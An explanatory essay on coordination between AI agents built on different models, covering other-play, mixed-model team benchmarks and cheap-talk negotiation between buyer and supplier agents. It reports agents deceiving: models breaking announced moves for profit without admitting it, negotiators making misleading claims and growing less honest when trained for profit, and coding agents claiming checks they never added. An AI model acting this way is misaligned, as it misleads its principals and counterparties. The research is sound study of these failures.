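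In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, training for this robustness raised the average score with separately trained partners (cross-play) from 6.74 to 15.8, but lowered the score with partners trained together (self-play) from 162 to 28. A company whose agents mostly work with one another would lose far more from this training than it gained with outside agents.

The learned symmetries don't solve the two-round game with two levers either, because repeating and switching still look like unrelated policies. Adding a third lever makes the game easier, because the players can then always match in the second round. If they match in the first round, they both repeat, since switching would leave them two levers to guess between. If they pick different levers, they both move to the one that neither has tried.

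Sometimes the task offers no such clue. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two players who must pick the same card when other-play gives them no basis for choosing. Its method lets each agent observe what the other is attending to, so that they can agree on a card. Agents connected through A2A would need to send that information in a message.

### Partners who follow conventions

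The 0.9 lever is safe only if the partner chooses it too. An other-play agent paired with a self-play agent scores nothing, which is worse than guessing, so a company could lose by being the only one to adopt other-play.

However, other-play becomes the better choice once more than about 11% of partners use it, if the rest are self-play agents spread evenly over the nine better levers. When a share p of partners use other-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9p on average and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9, and the two are equal when p is about 11%. The threshold is this low because the self-play agents are split across nine levers. If one vendor dominated the market and its agents always pulled lever 4, a newcomer who found this out would do better to pull lever 4 as well.

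The same weakness shows up in Cui and colleagues' results. Their other-play agents scored 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with the bot that signals through colours. They had been trained not to rely on colours, so they missed the bot's signals. They scored 8.55 with the bot that imitates people, far below the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues recorded with real players. But Hu and colleagues let players keep their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 45% of those games, while Cui and colleagues counted such games as zero.

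Yu and colleagues measured how much an agent's score depends on having a familiar kind of partner. They trained 30 Hanabi agents with three self-play methods and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they calculated how often the new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. Scores rose with this rate of agreement, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. They then continued training with partners that made a random move 20% of the time. For SAD, one of the three methods, this raised the average score with partners from the other two methods from 11.32 to 13.19, whereas other-play lowered it to 9.25.

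### Learning the partner's habits during play

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent instead works out its partner's habits while they play and adjusts to them. According to the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), partners in zero-shot coordination have trained with the same algorithm, while those in ad hoc teamwork may have trained in any way. An ad hoc agent therefore doesn't depend on other companies adopting its algorithm.

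The agent needs a chance to observe its partner. The original lever game has only one round, so an agent that has practised with many self-play partners can only guess among the nine better levers. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) used a version with ten levers that all pay 1 and two rounds, so the agent sees its partner's first choice before making its own second choice. The agent trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever, and was then paired with ten partners that between them used all ten levers.

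In training, the agent guessed correctly one time in five in the first round and always matched in the second, for an average score of 1.2. In the test it scored 0.6. It still earned 1.2 with the five familiar partners but nothing with the others, because it had never learned to follow a partner to an unfamiliar lever.

The researchers solved this by shuffling labels, as in other-play. Other-play does this to make an agent give up arbitrary conventions, whereas the researchers did it to show the agent many more conventions than its five partners had, so that it could learn to recognise them. The new agent matched one time in ten in the first round and always in the second, an average of 1.1 matches over the two rounds, with old and new partners alike.

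The gains in Hanabi were smaller. Agents that had practised with six SAD partners scored 13.09 with unfamiliar SAD agents, and relabelling raised this to 15.40. Relabelling also led the agents to give fewer colour hints, because an unfamiliar partner might misread them. This made them worse partners for agents trained by off-belief learning, which rely on colour hints for their literal meaning.

An agent that learns from its partner's behaviour must also be able to recover from its first mistake. In the lever game, a miss in the first round loses one point, and the second round follows immediately. But a hold may expire and the factory run out of parts before a buyer's agent learns that a supplier needs confirmations. If the manufacturer orders from that supplier once a year, the agent must also remember this until the next order. Unlike the players in these games, the agent could ask the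 supplier whether an acceptance is final, but only if it realised that suppliers differ.

A supplier's agent may also be learning, unlike the test partners in Hammond and Craggs's lever game, which never changed their habits. Suppose two adaptive agents pull different levers in the first round of a two-lever game, and each then switches to the lever the other just pulled. They will fail to match again, and will keep failing as long as both try to follow. A protocol could prevent this by stating which side adapts. A2A already makes one agent the client and the other the server, so it could require the client to follow the server's practice without defining new roles.

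## What experiments with teams of language models show

The Hanabi agents whose scores fell from 24 points to less than 3 with unfamiliar partners had each learned the game from scratch. Language models all start by training on large collections of human writing, so two agents built on different models might share enough habits to work together when first paired. They might also clash, since each developer then trains its model in its own way.

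Six recent experiments are relevant, but in each one a single research team wrote the instructions and connecting software for every agent, so the agents in a "mixed" team differed mainly in their models. The agents of a manufacturer and a supplier would also differ in their prompts, tools and memory. The MAST taxonomy has the same limitation, because it covers failures in frameworks that each had a single designer, who built the agents to work together.

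### What two copies of one model lose by sharing a task

Dividing a task between two agents lowers performance even when both run on the same model, so a fair test of mixed teams has to separate this loss from the effect of mixing models. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) measured the loss with mazes in *The Collaboration Gap*.

Each maze was a grid of 36 cells, drawn in text. Two agents each received a copy with about half of the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns to reach the goal. Nobody told them how to describe a cell or a move. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route they had agreed on. The score shows how much of the way they covered:

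```
score = (a − b) / a
```

- `a` is the length of the shortest path from start to goal.
- `b` is the distance still left from the last valid position.

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step path scores 0.75, and a pair that moves away from the goal can score below zero.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, with 100 runs in each setting. About half of the models had near-perfect scores when working alone with the full maze. When a single agent had to combine the two half-hidden maps, about a third of the models did clearly worse. When each model worked with a copy of itself and each agent held one of the maps, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone. The loss was especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger one.

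In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 unknowingly used different coordinate conventions. One gave each cell as row then column, and the other as column then row. Their opening messages didn't reveal the difference because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both conventions. This is another form of the "by Friday" error. A model that has read texts using both conventions can follow either, so identical training doesn't guarantee that two agents will choose the same one.

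*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in programming. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each adds one feature in its own workspace. Each agent sees only its own assignment but can message the other at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers made sure the two features could coexist, although the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

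Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent implementing one of two features, completed about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that implemented both features succeeded about twice as often. It had the advantage of seeing both assignments and all of the code. A manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent lack that advantage, since neither can see into the other's systems.

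### Different models in the same maze

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, with at least 50 runs for each pairing. A pair usually performed no better than its stronger model. OpenAI's o3 did worse with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini than with a copy of itself, even though o3 could veto any bad move.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. A difference in skill can't easily explain this, since a mixed pair should then do at least as well as two copies of the weaker model. The result suggests that the two models' habits clashed. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from its own family.

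Other pairings went better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1 than any of the three models did when paired with a copy of itself, though the differences were within the margin of error. Grok 3 mini stayed close to its own high score with several partners. In one run, its partner wrongly objected to a move and proposed going back. Grok 3 mini pointed out the confusion, restated what each of them could see on the map, and checked that they now agreed.

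Same-model pairs disagreed less often than mixed pairs, with 40% lower odds of a disagreement after adjusting for factors such as model strength. When they did disagree, the two kinds of pair were about equally likely to be arguing about strategy or coordinates rather than the contents of a cell. Fewer disagreements aren't always a good sign, since the two copies of Grok 3 would have benefited from an early argument about rows and columns.

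### Mixed teams in a survival game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic comparison. In its game, ALEM, three agents explore a simulated world, gather materials, make tools, build and fight. They can broadcast messages and keep notes. Some achievements count towards a base score, while those that reward joint work count towards a coordination score. In a synchronous task, for example, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. In a handover task, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time.

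Tessera and colleagues first tested 13 models in teams of three copies, with 10 runs per difficulty level for commercial models and 20 for open ones. On the hardest level, the average coordination score was 6.9% of the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 17.5%. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score, at 11.8%, but its coordination score was 4.2%, lower than those of several much smaller models. A company that chooses a model for its skill at working alone could therefore get one that coordinates poorly.

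They then tested six mixed teams on the hardest level, with 10 runs each (20 for the all-Gemma team). They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each model played with two copies of itself.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Coordination: average of same-model teams | Coordination: mixed team | Coordination: lowest same-model team | Change in base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
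| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | 8.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 | +1.0 |

(For the first four teams, the mixed-team scores here follow from the published same-model scores and differences.)

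All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of their same-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Base scores rose for five of the six mixed teams, and by 1.1 points on average across all six.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop in coordination. The weakest point in the comparison is Gemini's score of 17.5, which comes from ten runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5. Gemini is in four of the six mixed teams. If its true score were 13.5, the average of the members' scores would fall by 1.3 points for each of those four teams, but all six teams would still score below their members' average.

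It is less clear that the models' habits clashed. Suppose three agents understand each other perfectly but differ in skill. One completes its part of any task 60% of the time, and the other two complete theirs 30% of the time, all independently.

| | Average of the three same-model teams | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Task in which all three must succeed | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Task in which one success is enough | 75.0% | 80.4% |

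The mixed team does worse on the first kind of task because a strong agent's effort is wasted whenever a weak one fails. It does better on the second kind because every team now has a strong agent. The direction of each difference is the same for any unequal percentages. ALEM counts an achievement once if any agent unlocks it, so the base score resembles the second kind of task, while the hardest joint tasks resemble the first. Unequal skill alone could therefore produce the pattern Tessera and colleagues found.

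However, this effect can't lower a mixed team's score below that of a team made up only of its weakest model. Three of the six teams scored below that level, two of them by half a point or less. The third, with Gemini as warrior and two Gemma models, scored 5.0, although even the weaker Gemma model scored 8.8 with copies of itself. This result is the experiment's best evidence of a real clash, but the same three models scored 8.6 after they exchanged roles, so a poor choice of roles may explain much of the loss.

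Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have to align their communication conventions, their actions or how far ahead they plan. They treat the results as initial evidence because they tested only six teams in one game.

### Why Hanabi gave a different result

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in Hanabi, with teams of two to five players and ten games for each team size. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 of the 25 points. The researchers also tested mixed teams, using a version in which each agent kept its own notes from turn to turn. In that version, teams made up only of Grok 3 mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 mini agent joined between one and four o4-mini agents, the mixed teams' average was between these two averages. Scores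 did not collapse as Hu and colleagues had seen with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Part of the disagreement with ALEM comes from the choice of baseline. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether the mixed score lay between the weaker and the stronger model's scores, and three of ALEM's six mixed teams also met that standard. But the baseline doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the mixed Hanabi team seems to have beaten the kind of average that every mixed ALEM team fell short of. Grok 3 mini made only a fifth of the moves in this team of five, so a simple weighted average would predict a gain of about 0.7 points over an all-o4-mini team (a fifth of the 3.6 points between the two models). The actual gain was about 1.7 points.

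The two games also differ in what the agents have to communicate. In Hanabi, an agent picks from a list of legal moves, and a hint about colour or number has a literal meaning that any partner can use. ALEM's agents write free text, and to mine a rock together they have to agree on the target, the participants and the exact step. Agents can misunderstand such a message in more ways, but they can also use free text to correct a misunderstanding.

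Time pressure may matter too. A Hanabi player has no time limit on its turn, but in ALEM an agent that arrives one step late can miss a synchronous task altogether. Same-model teams generally did better on handover tasks than on the strictest synchronous ones, where even Gemini earned only 18% of the available points. A small difference in how two models time their actions would do the most harm on those strict synchronous tasks.

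Finally, the language models in Hanabi averaged only 11 or 15 points, so they probably had few private codes for a new partner to misread, unlike the agents trained by reinforcement learning. This could change as developers train models specifically for teamwork. Ramesh and colleagues improved a small model's Hanabi play with further training and suggest continuing with self-play, which could produce such codes.

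All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. A different pair might have done as badly as Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did in the maze.

### Groups that cannot talk

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, tested language models in a game where players cannot send each other messages. Each player secretly picks a number every round, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. After each round, all players receive the same feedback. It gives the exact error, such as "too low by 25", in half of the games and only the direction in the other half. The researchers matched the group sizes and targets to an earlier experiment with people.

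The table shows the share of games that groups of two or three players solved, out of 44 games for each kind of feedback. The same-model results are for a plain prompt with no instruction to reason step by step.

| Group | Exact error | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.9% | 68.2% |
| Mixed models | 13.6% | 79.5% |

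The mixed groups did about as well as the others with direction-only feedback, but they solved only 6 of the 44 games with exact feedback, which ought to make the game easier. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, same-model groups did even better, solving 47.7% to 100% of the games with exact feedback.

The small mixed groups that failed with exact feedback came close, finishing an average of 1.5 away from the target. If two players' total is one below the target and each adds one, the total is then one too high. If each then subtracts one, they are back where they started. The group would win if only one player changed its number, but the game doesn't determine which one should.

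People often solved this by not changing their numbers. In the largest groups, 19% of players kept the same number for an entire game when feedback was exact. No language model did so in any condition, and most models changed their numbers by more than the error required. Copies of one model may sometimes avoid the problem because they divide the correction in the same way. Two copies that each correct half of the error can succeed in the next round, but a pair of different models will overshoot if one corrects half and the other corrects all of it. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

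General advice didn't help much. When Maini and colleagues told same-model groups to develop consistent and distinct roles, and also showed them the group's total, the groups took longer in five of six comparisons. Every agent received the same advice, so it didn't determine who should react less. With a more specific rule, such as "player A corrects the whole error and everyone else keeps their number", a group would usually win in the second round of a game with exact feedback. This rule specifies who adapts, as does a rule that makes the client follow the server's practice.

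The models in this experiment were old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may keep their numbers more often. Training can also change this behavior. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason, and by the end of training it almost always kept it. Groups often solved the most games partway through this training, when their agents sometimes kept their numbers and sometimes changed them.

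### Teams that overrule the member who knows

A common argument for combining models is that they have different knowledge. The benefit depends on whether the team relies on the member with the relevant knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote.

In one ranking task, a team had to order 15 items by their value to survivors of a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's error was about 79% higher than that of the expert working alone, and about 82% higher when the researchers told the team who the expert was. Teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, teams of GPT-4o mini and teams with two agents of each all did worse than their expert in the ranking tasks, so mixing models did not cause or fix the problem.

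The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert said a heater should stay near the bottom of the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more often did significantly worse compared with their expert, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. For the order of 500 parts, suppose the carrier's agent knows the journey will take five days and the other agents expect three. If they agree on four, the parts will arrive a day later than the factory planned for.

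This readiness to compromise makes a team harder to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result barely changed. A team that always deferred to a confident expert would be easier to mislead.

The researchers also tested mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. In these tests, the expert could change from one question to the next, and the researchers identified it from the models' own answers.

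| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams of language models fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always picks a correct member when it has one. This range is for teams that were not told which member was the expert. Those teams scored only 0.5 to 2 percentage points below the best single model on four benchmarks, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. The paper's conclusion also applies the range to teams that were told who the expert was, but its results do not support this. Telling the team reduced the shortfall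 on Humanity's Last Exam from 41% to 24%, and informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

These results are more favourable to mixed teams than the title suggests, but they depend on information that a real team would rarely have. The manufacturer's agent usually can't know which agent is best informed about a question, since an agent card contains only its builders' own claims.

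### What messages can settle

When Tessera and colleagues removed messages from same-model teams on ALEM's hardest level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, and the larger Gemma model's (31B) fell from 8.8 to 3.8. Their base scores changed much less. Timing came up in 35.7% of Gemini's messages, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's.

In CooperBench, messages between agents made no statistically significant difference to how often the merged code passed the tests. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, and with four of the five models, messages substantially reduced the number of conflicts between the two sets of changes.

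Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where the agents edit from what they write. In one task, two agents agreed on which lines each would change, so their edits fitted together, but they never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed. ALEM's rules define what counts as success, so its agents mostly have to settle who does what, where and when. Two programmers also have to agree on a design, as two companies have to agree on what "delivered" means.

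The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One announced that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and received no answer.

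More messages would help most directly with the last group, because in the other cases the information had arrived or the promise had been clear. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents back up their claims with something the partner can check, such as the exact definition of a new function. In an order for parts, a reservation number that the buyer's agent can look up would be better evidence than a message saying the parts are set aside.

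What an agent says first also seems to matter. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent opened with a plan and in 51.5% of the others. There were about two plans per question in runs without conflicts and 1.3 per question in runs with them. The researchers see questions as a symptom of trouble, because agents that are already confused ask more of them. These are correlations, but they support having a sales agent restate every order.

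Both tests of messaging used teams whose members were all the same model, so they don't show whether messages help mixed teams more or less. Messages might help more because a mixed team has more differences to resolve, or less because its members may interpret the same message differently.

### Whether the rules of the exchange change the result

None of these six experiments compares A2A with a rival protocol. A2A could carry almost any of their conversations, including the one in which two agents mixed up rows and columns. But several experiments change the rules of the exchange while keeping the models the same, and the rules can matter a good deal.

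In the maze, results depended on which model spoke first. A pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained the map's symbols but not how it would refer to a cell. o3 then partly copied this looser style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

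Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a second copy of the weaker model replaced it. This one message considerably improved the results of both weaker models they tested. It couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the map. When o3 joined a conversation between two weak models later, it helped less the longer they had already talked. Conventions seem to form in the first few messages and then persist, so a good standard opening could help more than a good repair procedure.

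Davidson and colleagues are sceptical of fixed protocols. They argue that nobody can define one in advance for every situation or force agents under different owners to follow it. Both points are fair, but their result suggests a more limited use for a standard. It could require each side to begin by stating its units, reference points and terms, and leave the rest of the conversation unrestricted. An A2A extension could add this requirement, although its writers would still have to foresee which terms need stating.

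Written rules about the task itself can help even more. In ALEM, Gemma 31B had a coordination score of 0.7 when Tessera and colleagues gave it only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8 when they added the rules for joint tasks and cues during play about what each target required. The equivalent in the parts trade would be telling both agents that an order is binding only after a confirmation.

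The discussion format also made some difference to the accuracy of Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams. On Humanity's Last Exam, teams that knew who the expert was answered 23% of the questions correctly with a standard debate procedure, 31% when members could abstain, and 36% in open discussion. On MMLU Pro, the three formats were within two points of each other. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

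To separate the effect of a protocol from that of the models, an experiment would have to run the same tasks with same-model and mixed teams under at least two protocols. Maini and colleagues come closest, although their players received feedback from the game and not from each other. They varied both the feedback and the mix of models, and found that how much mixing models hurt performance depended heavily on the feedback. Mixed groups did about as well as same-model groups when they learned only the direction of the error, but mostly failed when they learned its exact size. A protocol that gives agents more precise information could therefore make a mixed team perform worse, unless it also specifies which agents should act on that information.

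## Why a common protocol does not give agents common goals

The agents in the maze and survival experiments shared a goal, so each could treat its partners' messages as attempts to help. A buyer and a supplier share only some goals. Suppose their agents have agreed on every question of format and meaning, including that "by Friday" means at the factory by 5 p.m. that day. If the supplier's agent writes, "We can deliver 500 parts by Friday," the buyer's agent will understand the message but still have to decide whether to believe it.

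### When a promise carries no information

Suppose the supplier can meet the deadline half of the time, and only the supplier knows whether it can meet this one. The manufacturer can order from this supplier or from a more expensive one that always delivers on time. The table shows what each company gains or loses.

| | Manufacturer orders from this supplier | Manufacturer orders from the expensive supplier |
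|---|---|---|
| **Supplier can deliver by Friday** | Manufacturer +$4,000, supplier +$2,000 | Manufacturer +$1,000, supplier $0 |
| **Supplier can't deliver by Friday** | Manufacturer −$6,000, supplier +$1,000 | Manufacturer +$1,000, supplier $0 |

The supplier profits even when it delivers late. If the buyer's agent believed a promise of on-time delivery, a sales agent that maximises profit would make that promise whether or not the supplier could keep it, so the buyer's agent learns nothing from it. An order from this supplier would lose the manufacturer $1,000 on average (an equal chance of gaining $4,000 or losing $6,000), so the buyer's agent chooses the expensive supplier.

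Both companies are worse off as a result. If the supplier always told the truth and the buyer's agent could rely on that, the manufacturer would gain $2,500 on average and the supplier $1,000. Instead, the manufacturer gains $1,000 and the supplier nothing. Even a supplier with all 500 parts in stock loses the order, because the buyer's agent can't tell its true message from a false one.

Economists call such messages cheap talk: they cost nothing to send, the receiver can't verify them, and they don't bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much a better-informed sender can communicate this way depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything. A sender that wants the same decision whatever the facts,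 like the supplier here, may be unable to convey anything.

Between these extremes, a sender can credibly give a rough figure but not an exact one. Suppose the supplier has anywhere from 0 to 1,000 parts, all equally likely. The manufacturer wants to order exactly what the supplier has, while the supplier always wants an order for 100 more. (Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference from its ideal order.) If the buyer's agent believed exact figures, the sales agent would add 100 to every one. With Wolitzky's formula, the most it can credibly convey is one of two messages:

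- "Fewer than 300", after which the manufacturer orders 150, the middle of that range.
- "300 or more", after which the manufacturer orders 650.

A supplier with exactly 300 parts would like an order for 400. The two messages lead to orders that each differ from that by 250, so it has no preference between them. A supplier with fewer parts does better with the first message, and one with more does better with the second, so neither has a reason to lie. If the supplier wanted an order that exceeded its stock by 250 parts or more, even these two messages would stop being informative. A protocol could require an exact whole number in a field called `partsAvailable`, but the number would be no more informative than a choice between "fewer than 300" and "300 or more".

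### What a protocol can add

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, claims that a sender can withhold but can't falsify. Protocols can move a message along this range. The table shows how several additions to a protocol would change the supplier's profit from a false promise.

| Addition | Supplier's profit from promising Friday and delivering late |
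|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Verified identity | $1,000, minus the profit on any future orders it loses |
| Proof of the agent's authority | $1,000 |
| Signed promise with a $2,000 penalty for lateness | −$1,000 |
| Payment held until the parts arrive | $1,000 |
| Payment held, and refunded if the parts are late | −$500, if the wasted delivery costs $500 |

Verified identity lets the manufacturer connect a late delivery with a particular supplier and buy elsewhere next time. This deters the supplier if it expects more than $1,000 of profit from future orders, but it doesn't change the incentives in a single order. The deterrent also fails if the supplier can return under a new name or if the manufacturer's agent ignores the supplier's record. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 repeatedly bought services from experts who knew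 more than the buyers about which services the buyers needed. The buyers chose mostly on price and didn't punish dishonesty enough to stop it, so fraud became widespread. Reputation might work better in the parts trade, because a late delivery is easier to detect than an unnecessary service.

Proof of authority would prevent either company from escaping a bad deal by claiming that its agent had exceeded its instructions. Google's payments protocol already has signed mandates for buyers' agents, and a similar document could show that the sales agent may commit the supplier to orders of up to 1,000 parts. The incentive to overstate capacity would remain, because a fully authorised agent can still make a false promise.

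A signature on the promise itself proves who made it. To make the promise credible, the companies also need a penalty larger than the profit from lying. With a $2,000 penalty, a supplier that can't deliver by Friday would lose $1,000 overall by promising to, so it stays silent. The buyer's agent can then believe the suppliers that do promise. The penalty gives force to the commitments that Singh proposed for defining messages. But somebody has to enforce it, and it covers only what the promise mentions. A supplier penalized only for lateness might meet the deadline by skipping an inspection.

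In the fourth arrangement, a third party holds the manufacturer's payment until delivery. This protects the manufacturer from a supplier that takes the money and sends nothing. It doesn't discourage lateness unless the release depends on the date, since a supplier that delivers late still gets paid. A refund for late delivery removes the supplier's incentive to lie but gives the manufacturer one, because it could deny that the parts arrived on time and keep both the parts and the money. The third party therefore needs evidence that neither company controls, such as the carrier's scan at the factory gate.

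The protocol could also carry proof of the supplier's stock. If an independent warehouse signs the stock figure, the supplier can withhold it but can't change it. A supplier with plenty of parts would want to show the figure, so the buyer's agent can treat a refusal as a bad sign. The proof becomes outdated as soon as the supplier sells the same parts to somebody else.

According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), most research on dishonest agents either diagnoses the behaviour or tries to train it out of the model. The paper proposes that marketplace operators design incentives for honesty instead. An operator can suspend a seller or keep its deposit. Two companies that connect directly through A2A have no such operator, so they need a contract or an outside service to set those incentives.

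### Agents that bargain for different principals

The theory assumes that each agent competently pursues profit for its own side. Language models often don't, and in the experiments both honest and dishonest agents used their information poorly.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games in which players announce a move and then privately choose one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves, so these departures were not quite broken promises. Some also helped the group, as when all players have announced that they won't do a job that somebody must do, and one does it anyway. More relevantly, in games with two options, models took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by breaking their word. They usually didn't acknowledge that they were doing so in their written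 reasoning.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries such as rice and tuna. Each agent had a limit price, and in some runs only one of them knew the other's limit. A separate model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for claims that were misleading but technically true. The less-informed agents were mildly trusting.

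The better-informed agent got the smaller share of the gains with every model, although game theory predicts the reverse. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obtained 70% of the available gains as the buyer. The less-informed agent tended to start from an ambitious price, and the better-informed agent conceded towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for deals with several terms. The agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

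A supplier's agent may not remain this clumsy. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents struck better deals and became less honest. Training buyers and sellers together favoured sellers and reduced the two sides' combined gains.

Almost all of these negotiations ended in a deal, whereas the supplier in the payoff table lost the order. This is partly because every pair of limit prices in the grocery experiment made a deal worthwhile. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a supplier's and a purchaser's agents almost never agreed in one condition, where their information was moderately unequal. Each group had only three runs, so this is weak evidence of how often trade would break down.

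### When one side has the stronger agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small Haiku 4.5 model instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

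Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at about 4, the midpoint of the scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manufacturer with a weak purchasing agent might likewise overpay for years without noticing, since each order would arrive as agreed.

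All the agents in Project Deal came from one developer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

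But a stronger model didn't always get the better share. When the developers' strongest models negotiated with each other, Alibaba's Qwen kept 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A manufacturer could therefore get different prices from two equally capable purchasing agents, even with the same supplier and protocol.

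The message format also affected who gained. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but with two of Google's models the outcome shifted in the seller's favour. A standard that replaces free text with structured offers would therefore favour some companies over others, even if its rules were the same for all of them.

The two studies' findings on instructions seem to conflict. Anthropic found no significant effect from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Among the factors Liang and Xu varied, the patience they assigned to each agent accounted for 90% of the variation in how the gains were divided. The results probably differ because aggression is a style of bargaining, while patience determined how much an agent lost by waiting, and both agents knew the figures. A real supplier would have to convince the buyer's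 agent that it could wait without losing much, and "we're in no hurry" is another claim it could make whether or not it was true.

Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. For the order of 500 parts, ordinary software could recalculate the supplier's costs and block any contract that loses money. Each company can add such a check without the other's cooperation. The check wouldn't reveal that a better agent could have obtained a better price.

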